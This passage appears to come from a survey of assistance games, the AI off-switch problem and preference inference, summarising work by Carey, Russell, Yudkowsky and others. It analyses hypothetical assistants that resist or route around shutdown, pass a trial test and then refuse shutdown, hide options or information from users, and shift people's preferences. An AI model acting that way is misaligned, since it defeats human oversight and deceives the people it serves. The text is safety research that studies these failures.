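In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The assistant chooses between a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe route worth 1. The human recommends a route before each choice. In 10 per cent of cases, the programmers wrote a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so the assistant values the risky route at 2 or 54. It then takes the risky route whatever θ is and whatever the human recommends.

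In 5 per cent of cases, the assistant is faulty and θ = 1. Losing 50 in those cases lowers the expected total by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 1.45, so the human expects to lose by using the assistant, however well they play.

Carey then varies the example to see whether an off-switch would help:

- If there is a shutdown option partway along the risky route, the faulty assistant ignores the order to use it. It expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from stopping.
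- If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can recommend the safe route and then order a shutdown if the assistant takes the risky one. This earns 1 when the assistant works and 0 when it is faulty, for an expected total of 0.9.
- If the assistant can also go around the place where the shutdown option is available, the faulty assistant does so, and the loss returns.

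He also tries to repair the last version by changing the assistant's reward for shutting down. If the reward is large, the assistant shuts down even when it is working properly, and so produces nothing. If the reward equals what the assistant would have expected from continuing, it accepts shutdown when bypassing the off-switch has a slight disadvantage, but avoids shutdown when bypassing has a slight benefit, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something else.

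Milli and colleagues' test for bad models can also fail. Carey imagines an assistant whose program treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same. During the trial period, the human always takes the good one, and the assistant concludes that it predicts the human perfectly. Afterwards, it always takes the bad one. If the good action is obeying a shutdown order, the assistant will pass the test and then never shut down.

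A sign error with a loss of 50 is an extreme example, but it is uncorrectable because the assistant gives it zero probability. Carey has the assistant assume that the human chooses at random less than 1 per cent of the time and otherwise recommends the best route. If the assistant also gave the reversed formula its true probability of 10 per cent, it would treat a recommendation of the safe route as almost conclusive evidence against that formula, because a human with the reversed objective would hardly ever recommend that route. The probability of the reversed formula would fall to about 0.1 per cent, and the assistant would take the safe route.

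Carey answers that designers would have to make the assistant uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Real systems will use approximations, and the off-switch is for cases where those approximations fail. He therefore wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. The assistant should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework, but he does not build one.

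### Russell and Yudkowsky

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) explains the objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and includes an exchange between Russell and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Alexander illustrates the objection with an assistant that has learned a badly distorted version of what people want. It aims to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People trying to shut it down point out that it does not know the colour, and that they would probably use the right one if it left the universe to them. The assistant asks which colour they prefer, they answer "red", and it no longer has any reason to let them stop it.

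Russell replies that this assistant was never uncertain in the way he proposes. Its prior gives zero probability to everything except paperclips in a few colours, so the story only repeats the familiar point that a machine with a fixed objective has an incentive to avoid being switched off. An assistant with a weak prior would narrow its beliefs gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously in the meantime.

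Russell also addresses the option of learning first. He argues that continuing to observe is itself an action, and the assistant may not know whether people would approve of it, because it might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it observes. The off-switch argument then applies to observing as it does to any other action, so the assistant should announce its plan and let people decide. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with it.

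Yudkowsky answers that absolute certainty is irrelevant, because an assistant stops exploring once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering. It can foresee that moment and protect itself until then. He claims that any learning rule people now know how to state would settle so far from human values that maximizing the result would destroy everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce a machine that nobody needed to stop, but nobody would be able to stop it either, and if its designers had left out a line of code, it would not let them add it.

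Russell and Yudkowsky agree on more than this suggests. Russell disagrees that teaching a machine to learn preferences merely moves the problem up a level. He argues that someone who can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head makes real progress by writing down an algorithm and proving it correct. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he denies that having such a rule helps with shutdown.

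Yudkowsky is right about when the assistant stops asking. In the example where asking a question lowers utility by 0.01, it stops with a 4 per cent chance of harm still unresolved. Russell is also right about observing, but his point assumes that people judge the assistant's plan correctly. Arbital's assistant expects people who shut it down to end up with 70 when they could have had 95, so it regards the shutdown as a mistake. A rational human who knew the true objective would not make that mistake, so the assistant must either doubt the human's judgement or think the human lacks some information.

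Alexander concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the assistant can end up with a model of what people want that is wrong and that nobody can correct. He thinks everything Russell writes makes sense if it cannot, and everything Yudkowsky writes makes sense if it can. The exchange does not settle the question, because Yudkowsky does not prove that every rule people can state would fail, and Russell does not show how to write a prior that leaves nothing important out. Russell adds that an assistant whose final objective was only very slightly wrong would probably still serve people far better than their own unaided efforts.

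### Deference or the prior

A defender of the uncertainty approach can deny that the problem has much to do with deference. Suppose that one of the assistant's candidate objectives is what people want, and that it refuses to be shut down because it expects its own decisions to score 95 and theirs to score 70. If it is right, its refusal leaves people better off, and they would presumably have agreed if they had known what it knew. If it is wrong, it holds a false belief, and a more capable assistant should hold fewer false beliefs. On this view, the only remaining task is to give the assistant a prior that includes the truth, which any assistant needs.

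The weak point is the claim that capability removes false beliefs. More intelligence helps an assistant correct mistakes about facts, such as how people will react to a plan, but it doesn't correct the rule the assistant uses to infer preferences from behaviour, because the assistant relies on that rule to decide what counts as a mistake. If the rule assumes that people most want whatever they do most often, a more intelligent assistant will only be better at finding out what they do most often.

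The defence therefore correctly locates the problem, but it brings back Neth's objection that designers still have to get the prior right. Uncertainty gives them time to notice errors while the assistant is still learning, which may help a lot if learning takes years but very little if it takes hours. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts that uncertainty matters only while there is information left to gain, but does not find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling and rejects the approach for other reasons.

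How the assistant responds to a press of the switch depends heavily on its prior. The assistant in the earlier example sees only one chance in about 30,000 that its action is bad. If it is certain of its model, it treats the press as a rare event within that model. If it instead gives even a one in 1,000 chance that its whole model is wrong in a way that would make people press the switch, the press raises that chance to about 97 per cent. If it also thinks that such an error would lose 100, it expects to gain about 0.1 from deferring, ten times what it loses by asking, so it would have asked in the first place.

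This allowance for error would cover some of Carey's cases, but the designers have to describe the possibility that the model is wrong in enough detail for the assistant to recognize evidence for it. The probability assigned to that possibility also falls whenever people approve an action, so after a long uneventful period the assistant may stop asking just before it meets a situation where its model fails.

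### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work keeps uncertainty as the source of deference and tries to make the human's corrections more effective. Lazarski and Fisac describe the assistant that always builds the wrong block shape as "short-term incorrigible", and they calculate a limit on how much a single human move can correct it. Suppose k next moves are equally good for the human's goal, m are equally good for the rival goal, and the human makes a move that is good for both. If the assistant expects people to act as though alone, that move will multiply its odds on the true goal by at most m/k, however rational it assumes the human to be. In the block game m/k is 2, so one move can raise a probability of 10 per cent to only about 18 per cent.

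That ceiling disappears, as in the block game, if the assistant expects people to choose moves that reveal their goals. Lazarski and Fisac argue that this expectation makes an assistant more responsive to people even when its model of them is inaccurate. This is a good answer when the assistant has become confident in the wrong goal from the list, but it doesn't help when the right goal is missing from the list, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Carey. Correcting a goal is also different from switching off an assistant that would rather continue.

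Other researchers doubt that uncertainty is enough. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's stated preferences as messages from which the assistant learns. It finds that uncertainty is necessary for the assistant to leave the switch alone when people are not perfectly rational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds two requirements. Preferences are incomplete if some pairs of options have no ranking, not even a tie. Utilities are non-Archimedean if no quantity of one good can make up for the loss of another. If the assistant ranked staying correctable above everything else in this way, a loss of 0.01 could no longer outweigh it.

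A third group of proposals gives the assistant a reason to accept shutdown that does not depend on what it still has to learn. *Corrigibility Transformation* starts from any goal, whether or not it concerns human preferences, and constructs a version that accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a check on whether the off-switch still works, that is, whether the assistant would turn off if it waited and the human ordered it to. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Together with some other conditions, this makes an agent ignore how likely it is to be shut down at any given time when it chooses what to do. Such an agent would have no more reason to resist shutdown after fifteen observations of the human than after none.

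## Errors in inferring what people want

Designers of an assistance game must specify how people's behaviour depends on what they want, rather than what they want. The assistant uses this description, its human model, every time it updates its posterior. Critics say the approach therefore only moves the risk of a wrong objective into the assistant's inference.

The critics are right about where the errors would arise. Whether those errors do less damage depends on how much a small mistake in the human model distorts the inferred objective and how much a person loses when an assistant pursues a slightly wrong objective.

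### How behaviour becomes evidence

The usual model of human behavior is the exp(β·Q) rule that the cooking assistant used, known as the Boltzmann or noisily rational model. A larger β means the human makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose someone chooses each evening between going to bed and watching another episode. The assistant considers two objectives. In the first, sleep is worth 1 more than the episode, and in the second, it is worth 1 less. Each evening spent watching multiplies the assistant's odds on the second objective by e^β. If β is 1 and the odds start even, five evenings of watching raise the probability of the second objective to 99.3 per cent. If β is 0.1, they raise it to only 62 per cent.

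The kind of error that the human model allows for matters as well as the amount. Many people who would rather sleep keep watching because the next episode starts by itself. If the model gave these people an 80 per cent chance of watching, and people who prefer the episode a 90 per cent chance, five evenings of watching would raise the probability that someone prefers the episode only to 64 per cent. The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes but treats each one as independent, so it can explain a persistent habit only as a preference.

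False beliefs can also lead an assistant to misjudge what someone wants. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, give the example of someone who looks for a mislaid phone in several unlikely places. This person is acting sensibly on a faulty memory. An assistant that assumes the person's memory is perfect might conclude that they wanted something else in those places.

### Preferences and irrationality

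Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an assistant cannot learn the human model from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure, including any biases, that turns the reward function into actions. Even if the observer already knows how the world works and what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner.

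Someone who spends their evenings watching the television series may like it and usually pick what they like, or hate it and usually pick the worse option. The Boltzmann model gives each evening's choice the same probability under both explanations, because reversing the sign of both β and the rewards leaves exp(β·Q) unchanged.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't reliably identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do.

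The explanation that most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include facts like these. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the accepted explanation is longer, and they call the claim a conjecture.

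Whatever the assistant does, its shortfall is at least half as large as the worst possible under some reward function that fits everything it has observed. A more capable assistant has the same problem, because the result holds even if the assistant can predict the person perfectly.

Designers therefore have to supply what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about one another's motives, so they presumably share such assumptions. Asking people what they want still requires normative assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour, and the human model has to specify how answers relate to wants. But few people would object to assuming that others mostly mean what they say.

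The result is less of an obstacle in practice than it may seem, because it rules out an assistant that starts with no assumptions about people, and nobody proposes to build one. But it also means designers cannot check a model of a person just by how well it predicts behaviour, since a model that gets the person's preferences backwards can predict equally well.

With some assumptions, an assistant can infer biases and preferences together. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) describes an assistant with priors over both a person's possible biases and their reward function. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a stock of products, this assistant did better than one that ignored biases. Zhu and colleagues had a program watch simulated people with imperfect memories navigate a maze, and it worked out how bad each person's memory was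 in fewer than 100 steps. In both cases, the researchers chose the family of possible biases, so the programs only had to identify the right one within it.

### Small errors in the human model

A realistic human model will be approximately right at best. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether the reward inferred with such a model is also approximately right, and prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

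The discouraging result applies to problems with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel. For any set of observed actions and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible human whose reward the program gets badly wrong, even though that human stays within the margin of the assumed model in every situation and the observed actions were the ones they were most likely to take. The squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

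The proof constructs this human by adding a bias towards exactly the actions in the data. Real people's biases do not depend on which of their actions a program recorded, so Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice.

Hong and colleagues' encouraging result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them prefer vanilla. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving that divergence halves the bound. They found that the condition fails in a simple navigation problem, though it held for many of the natural biases they tested.

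Ten people also played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and a program had to infer where the pad was from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the program's assumed model of the players from near-perfect play towards how these people actually played, the error in the inferred position fell. This is good evidence that better human models help, but the program had to infer only one number, and the researchers improved the model by mixing in behaviour they had already recorded.

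Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They work out which differences between people's real behaviour and the behaviour assumed by a human model keep the error in the inferred reward within a given size. If the Boltzmann model is exactly right, a program that relies on it infers a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. But they conclude that very mild misspecification of the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

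Skalse and Abate also object to the way Hong and colleagues measure errors. Suppose someone values tea 0.001 more than coffee, and a program infers that the person values coffee 0.001 more than tea. The numbers are almost the same, but the program serves the wrong drink every time. If the person values tea 1 more and the program infers 1,000 more, the numbers are far apart, but the program always serves the right drink. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), counted two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it could not distinguish small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that does not depend on the scale of the rewards. It is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they are exact opposites.

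A slight mistake about how people choose can reverse the preference inferred from their choices. Suppose someone picks the left-hand of two items 50.5 per cent of the time. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 0.01, this implies that the left-hand item is worth 2 units more to them. But if a slight habit of reaching to the left adds one percentage point, they would pick that item only 49.5 per cent of the time without the habit, so the right-hand item is actually worth 2 units more. If β is 1, the same choices imply a difference of only 0.02 units, so the reversal hardly matters. Small errors are most dangerous when people's choices are only weakly related to things they care about a great deal.

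Assuming the right type of irrationality seems to matter more than assuming the right amount. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this on randomly generated problems and in simulated driving. Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model made the inferences much worse. But in many cases, a program that assumed the right type of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, but the wrong amount still did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann model.

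### People who are still learning what they like

In most models of human behavior, people already know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an assistant for someone who is still learning what they want. Each of four options gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability and otherwise gives nothing. In each of 50 rounds, the human asks for an option, the assistant decides which one to use, and only the human sees the reward.

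The researchers simulated humans with five different learning rules. They trained an assistant for each rule, plus one for a human who already knows the best option and errs only at random. The table shows the change in total reward compared with having no assistant.

| How the simulated human chooses | Assistant with the right human model | Assistant that assumes the human already knows |
|---|---|---|
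| Usually asks for the option with the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a win and switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Asks for each option as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could still turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal learning rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the wrong assumption, the assistant was worse than no help in four of the five cases. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse even with the right assistant, because the training method only approximates the best policy.

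They also prove that a human and an assistant can get permanently stuck on a worse option. Suppose someone tries a new café, happens to get a bad coffee, and goes back to asking for the old one. An assistant that takes frequent requests as a sign of preference keeps choosing the old café. The person never tries the new one again, so they never discover that it is better, and their requests continue to look like a settled preference. They could also have got stuck without an assistant, but a better assistant would prevent this by occasionally choosing the new café for them.

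For three of the five learners, an assistant with the wrong assumption had a worse estimate of the true payoffs after only five requests than it had at the start.

An assistant that is wrong about how a person learns can also do harm. The human in the first row gained only from the assistant trained for that human's rule, and lost with every other assistant. But that same assistant also helped the humans in the next three rows. All the humans in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* were simulations with simple rules, so these numbers are weak evidence of how much real people would lose.

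### A rational human with no good move

In Lazarski and Fisac's block-building game, the assistant can infer the wrong goal even when the human knows the goal and is perfectly rational. If the assistant expects people to act as though they were alone, and its prior probability for shape A is below one third, it completes shape B even when the human wants shape A. It places a block on top if the human places one at the side, and at the side if the human places one on top.

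As a remedy, Lazarski and Fisac propose an algorithm they call pragmatic–pedagogic best response. The assistant models a simpler assistant, which assumes people act as though they were alone and usually chooses the response it calculates to be best. It then models a human who anticipates the simpler assistant's responses, and interprets the real human's moves as if they came from this modeled human.

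Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each misplaced block loses 1. With a prior of one quarter and a moderate error rate, the simpler assistant answers a side block with another side block about 40 per cent of the time, and a top block with another top block about 12 per cent of the time. The imagined human can then expect these rewards:

| | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Human wants A | 0.80 | −0.24 |
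| Human wants B | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A human who wants A therefore chooses the side, and one who wants B chooses the top. When the real assistant sees a block at the side, it builds A, however low its prior on A was. This argument depends on the simpler assistant's occasional errors. If that assistant always made its best response, it would complete B after either move, and the human would have no reason to prefer either.

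Lazarski and Fisac prove that the method is optimal in games where players are perfectly rational, each goal has its own signalling move, and signalling does not reduce the reward. With the rewards above, a side block raises the assistant's probability of A from 25 to about 86 per cent if it assumes a fairly rational human (β = 5), but only to about 40 per cent if it assumes an erratic one (β = 1). Lazarski and Fisac tested the method by calculation in the block game, without human participants.

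The method also depends on people knowing how the assistant will interpret them. If everyone acts as though alone, the original assistant builds the wrong shape for the 25 per cent of people who want A. The new assistant builds the right shape for them, but it also builds A for the half of people wanting B who happen to start at the side, so it is wrong 37.5 per cent of the time. It does better than the original only once more than a third of the people who want B have learned to start on top.

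People can learn how to get what they want from the new assistant, whereas nothing they learn would help them get A from the original. This advantage only helps if they have a chance to learn before a mistake does serious damage.

### People without a fixed objective

In the cases so far, the person had a true objective and the assistant failed to find it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton question whether people have such an objective. They argue that utility functions leave out much of what people value, that some options are not comparable for the person choosing, and that people often construct preferences from their values and reasons as the need arises. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

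Some evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann collect supports this view. People judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions they are asked. In a study by the psychologists Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of the choices.

An assistant can become confident in one of its candidate objectives even if none of them is true, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. Suppose someone puts family above work when asked about family first, and work above family when asked about work first. An assistant that ignores question order will see an even split and conclude that the person is indifferent. But the person may care deeply about both and have never settled how to trade them off.

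Designers could make θ more complicated, so that it includes the order of the questions or the person's considered view after reflection. That would help with the effects designers think of, but not with options that a person really cannot rank. A reward function gives each option a number, so it has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal. If an assistant chooses for someone between options that the person cannot rank, there is no correct θ that further evidence could reveal. Preferences can also change during the game, sometimes because of what the assistant does.

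### Several people with one assistant

In the basic game, the human gains nothing by misleading the assistant, since both receive the same reward. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study an assistant that serves several people with different rewards and maximizes some combination of them, such as the sum. Each person still wants to maximize their own reward, so people may have a reason to mislead the assistant.

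A heating system might average the temperatures that two people set. If one wants 20 degrees, the other wants 24, and both set what they want, the room reaches 22. If the second person sets 28 instead, the room reaches 24. The system then wrongly infers that the second person wants 28 degrees, and the first person has a reason to respond by setting 16.

Fickinger and colleagues apply the philosopher Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem about voting to cases where people care much more about what the assistant does later than about the demonstrations themselves. Ideally, each person would have one best way to behave, whatever the others did. An assistant that doesn't use chance can achieve this only by limiting the possible outcomes to two or by letting one person decide. The result assumes that people could have any preferences, so problems with a narrower range of preferences may have better solutions.

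People have less reason to misrepresent what they want if their demonstrations have consequences for them. In another version, people take turns operating the system and receive the reward from whatever they choose, so pretending means giving up something they like. Suppose a person's favourite option is worth 0.5 per turn and every other option at most 0.4, and the assistant makes a single choice at the end. With 51 turns, anyone who chooses something other than their favourite more than a tenth of the time loses more than 0.5, which the assistant's final choice cannot make up for.

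But even honest demonstrations may reveal too little. Suppose one person values X at 0.55 and Z at 0.45, while another values Y at 0.55 and Z at 0.45. Each keeps choosing their favourite, so the assistant never learns that Z would suit both almost as well and give by far the highest total reward. Fickinger and colleagues prove that an assistant that watches perfectly rational people for a while and then commits to one option can keep losing reward in every later round. Designers also have to decide whether to maximize the sum of people's rewards or, for example, the reward of whoever is worst off, and they can't settle that by observing behaviour.

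### Nearly right objectives

The inferred objective will probably be wrong in some respect, so it matters how much people lose when an objective is slightly wrong. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Russell took the view that an objective is good enough if it brings people 99.9 per cent of the attainable utility. This is hard to dispute, but designers cannot directly observe how much utility an objective will eventually yield. They can only judge how closely it seems to match what people want, for instance by checking how many of the things people care about are included.

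In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world with limited resources, where a person cares about several attributes and a machine's objective includes only some of them. They prove that under certain conditions, a machine that keeps optimizing such an objective drives the person's utility arbitrarily low. The machine takes resources away from whatever the objective omits, because doing so doesn't lower its score on the objective.

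For example, suppose a person cares about ten things and there are 100 units of resources to divide among them. The person's utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the ten amounts, so the best division is 10 units each. The machine's objective is the same sum but omits one thing, so it divides the resources equally among the other nine.

| Units left for the omitted thing | Value of the machine's objective | The person's utility |
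|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.72 | 23.03 |
| 1 | 21.58 | 21.58 |
| 0.01 | 21.67 | 17.07 |
| 0.0001 | 21.67 | 12.46 |

Taking the last unit raises the value of the machine's own objective by less than 0.1, but the person's utility falls without limit. A machine that optimized this objective only weakly would do little harm, but an optimal assistant pursues its objective as fully as any other planner.

The loss is much smaller if the person's utility is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts. The machine again leaves nothing for the omitted thing, but the person still gets 30.0 out of a possible 31.6, or about 95 per cent. Both objectives omit one thing out of ten, so the number of things included does not show how large the loss will be. The loss is larger in the first case because the person cannot do without the omitted thing.

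The effect of an inference error also depends on where the assistant acts. Hong and colleagues point out that people infer rewards so that a machine can act in new situations, and that some situations greatly magnify small differences between the inferred reward and the true one. Without knowing where the assistant will act, they cannot set an upper limit on how much worse it will perform.

Uncertainty gives an assistant an advantage over a machine with a fixed objective. In the earlier logarithmic case, an assistant that gave a 1 per cent probability to the tenth thing mattering as much as the others would maximize its expected reward by leaving about 0.11 units for that thing. The person would then get 19.5 out of 23.0. With a probability of 10 per cent, the assistant would leave about 1.1 units, and the person would get 21.7. Even slight doubt prevents the worst outcome, which is a good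 reason to give an assistant a long list of things that people might care about. Milli and colleagues similarly found that extra features did much less harm than missing ones.

The assistant's observations can also reduce that doubt. People seldom do anything to secure things they have never been short of, such as breathable air. If the human model implies that people work for whatever they value, the assistant will take their inaction as evidence that air does not matter to them, and will lower the 1 per cent probability it gave to the possibility that it does.

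Having the assistant infer the objective, instead of having designers specify it, therefore reduces the risk when the right objective is among the candidates and the assistant's model of the human accounts for roughly the kinds of errors people make. Better models and more data then both help. But if the assistant gives no weight to something essential, or mistakes a systematic bias for a preference, it can do as much damage as a machine whose designers specified the wrong objective. The mistake may also be harder to diagnose, since nobody wrote the objective down.

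Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can limit the loss from an incomplete objective by updating it as the machine works. An assistance game includes this kind of updating, but the updating stops once the assistant is too confident to treat people's actions as corrections.

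## How the assistant can change what people see and want

An assistant that knows exactly what a person wants can still affect that person in ways they might object to. The assistant's planning includes the person, whose later choices help determine their shared reward. Those choices depend on what the person sees and prefers, so a good planner has reason to consider how its actions affect both.

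### Hiding information for the human's benefit

In the basic game, both players see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which each player sees only part of it, and examines whether an assistant that shares the human's goal would ever reduce what the human can see.

An action is observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the human more information. One signal is less informative than another if somebody could produce it by deleting or scrambling parts of the other, without looking at the world again. For example, a list with some entries removed is less informative than the full list.

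In one example, the human wants to install CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics cards, and asks the computer which of ten versions are available. The assistant can remove versions from the list before the human sees it. Only the assistant knows which versions work with the machine's other software, and it cannot message the human, so its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. If four versions are available and only one is compatible, removing the other three raises the chance that a human choosing blindly succeeds from 25% to 100%.

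This is consistent with Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off. A human who knows the assistant's policy can learn from the shortened list which versions are compatible, and the full list does not contain that information. Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference for whole policies as well, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this sense. They also prove that the assistant never needs to hide anything, even in a single action, if it has no private information or can freely tell the human everything it has observed. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to arise even for assistants that can write to their users.

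An assistant may also interfere with what the human sees to find out what the human wants. Suppose the human is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster, both built around ordinary processors. The human cares a little about the brand of processor and a lot about whether a machine specializes in graphics processors. Later, the assistant will have to choose between an ordinary machine and a graphics machine for the human. The human's choice between the true options would reveal only the preferred brand, so the assistant has an incentive to make one machine look like a graphics machine and learn which type the human prefers. The incentive disappears if the two can communicate freely, because the human can then state the preference.

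Finally, the assistant may hide details because people make mistakes. Suppose a command has two possible settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The manual explains which setting is better and by how much. A summary explains only which is better, so someone who reads it values the better setting at 4, the average of 1 and 7. The human follows the Boltzmann rule, under which errors are more common when less is at stake. With β = 1, the human earns 3.86 on average after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary, so the assistant should show only the summary.

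That conclusion depends on how the human is modeled. If β is 0.1, the reader is very erratic and needs to know when the stakes are high, so the manual is worth 2.60 and the summary 2.39. An assistant that misjudges how error-prone its user is can therefore withhold information the user needs.

### How much hiding is worth

Emmons and colleagues tested the trade-off in a simulated choice among five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees only the first attribute. The assistant sees the second attribute of some products and can hide any product, which stops the human from choosing it. Hiding a product steers the human away from a poor second attribute, but it may also take away a product with an excellent first attribute. The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

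When the assistant had seen the second attribute of two products, a nearly random human did best if it hid four of the five, which amounts to making the choice itself. With more rational humans, it had to hide fewer. If it had no private information, every product it hid reduced the payoff. The set-up is simple enough to work out the average payoffs exactly for the two extreme kinds of human, when the assistant knows about two products:

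| Products hidden | Human who chooses at random | Human who always picks the best visible first attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Hiding one product adds only about 0.02 to the rational human's average payoff. This human can use information, so the assistant would help much more if it could share what it knows about the two products, which would raise the average payoff to about 1.40.

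All of this interference benefits the human if the assistant is right about θ and about how people decide. Users would probably mind some kinds more than others. Removing incompatible versions is roughly what people expect of a search filter, whereas disguising a machine gives the human a false choice, and withholding a manual is paternalistic. Emmons and colleagues prefer the word "interference" to "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. But few real users know the policy of the software they use, so for them the disguised machine would be deception in the ordinary sense.

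The interference becomes harmful when the assistant misjudges what the human wants. It then hides the options it considers bad, including those that would reveal the mistake. Interference also weakens the off-switch, since people can only stop an action they know about. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it.

### Engagement algorithms

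A system can also increase its reward by changing what people want. Russell's standard example, in *Human Compatible*, is software that selects social media content to maximize clicks. The software can get more clicks by showing people what they already like, or by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, so the software may push users towards extremes even though nobody gave it a political aim.

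This argument is about which behaviour the objective rewards, not how far any real platform has changed its users' views. An off-switch would not remove the incentive, as Neth points out, because a system can let people switch it off and still change what they want while it is running. People whose preferences have changed to suit the system also have less reason to switch it off.

Neth notes a related gap in the off-switch argument. Good's theorem assumes that gathering information does not change the decision-maker's options or utilities. But if the assistant proposes an expensive hotel to Alice, the proposal may make her want one, and her answer would then partly reflect the effect of being asked.

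### Why the game keeps θ fixed

In the standard assistance game, θ is drawn at random once and nothing can change it afterwards. The partially observable version by Emmons and colleagues keeps this rule. The rule is convenient because everything the human does is then evidence about the same quantity, and the whole game can be scored with one reward function.

In such a game, the assistant gains nothing by making the human easier to please, because the original θ still determines the reward. Problems arise when designers apply this model to people whose preferences change. Suppose an assistant shows someone gambling videos and the person develops a taste for them. An assistant that assumes a fixed θ must infer that the person liked gambling all along, even though the assistant caused the change.

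Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ vary from round to round, but that alone does not solve this problem. Their learning guarantees require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. They prove fundamental limits on learning to assist well when preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Influence is such a case, because the assistant's past actions help determine the next θ.

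### Which preferences to serve

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds the missing effect to a Markov decision process by letting the assistant's action change θ as well as the state of the world. The variable θ covers everything that affects how a person evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions. Predicting these changes is an ordinary planning problem, but the instruction to maximize the person's reward becomes ambiguous, because the person may evaluate the same events differently before and after the change.

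They illustrate this with Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. Ordinary Bob rates each exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100, and if the exposure stops he returns to his ordinary self. The best policy depends on which Bob does the rating:

| Whose evaluation counts | Best policy if Bob starts as his ordinary self |
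|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Expose him, if there are at least three steps |
| Bob as he was at the start | Leave him alone |
| Bob as he is at the end | Expose him, even if there is only one step |
| Every Bob that could exist, each of whom must be no worse off than without the system | Leave him alone |

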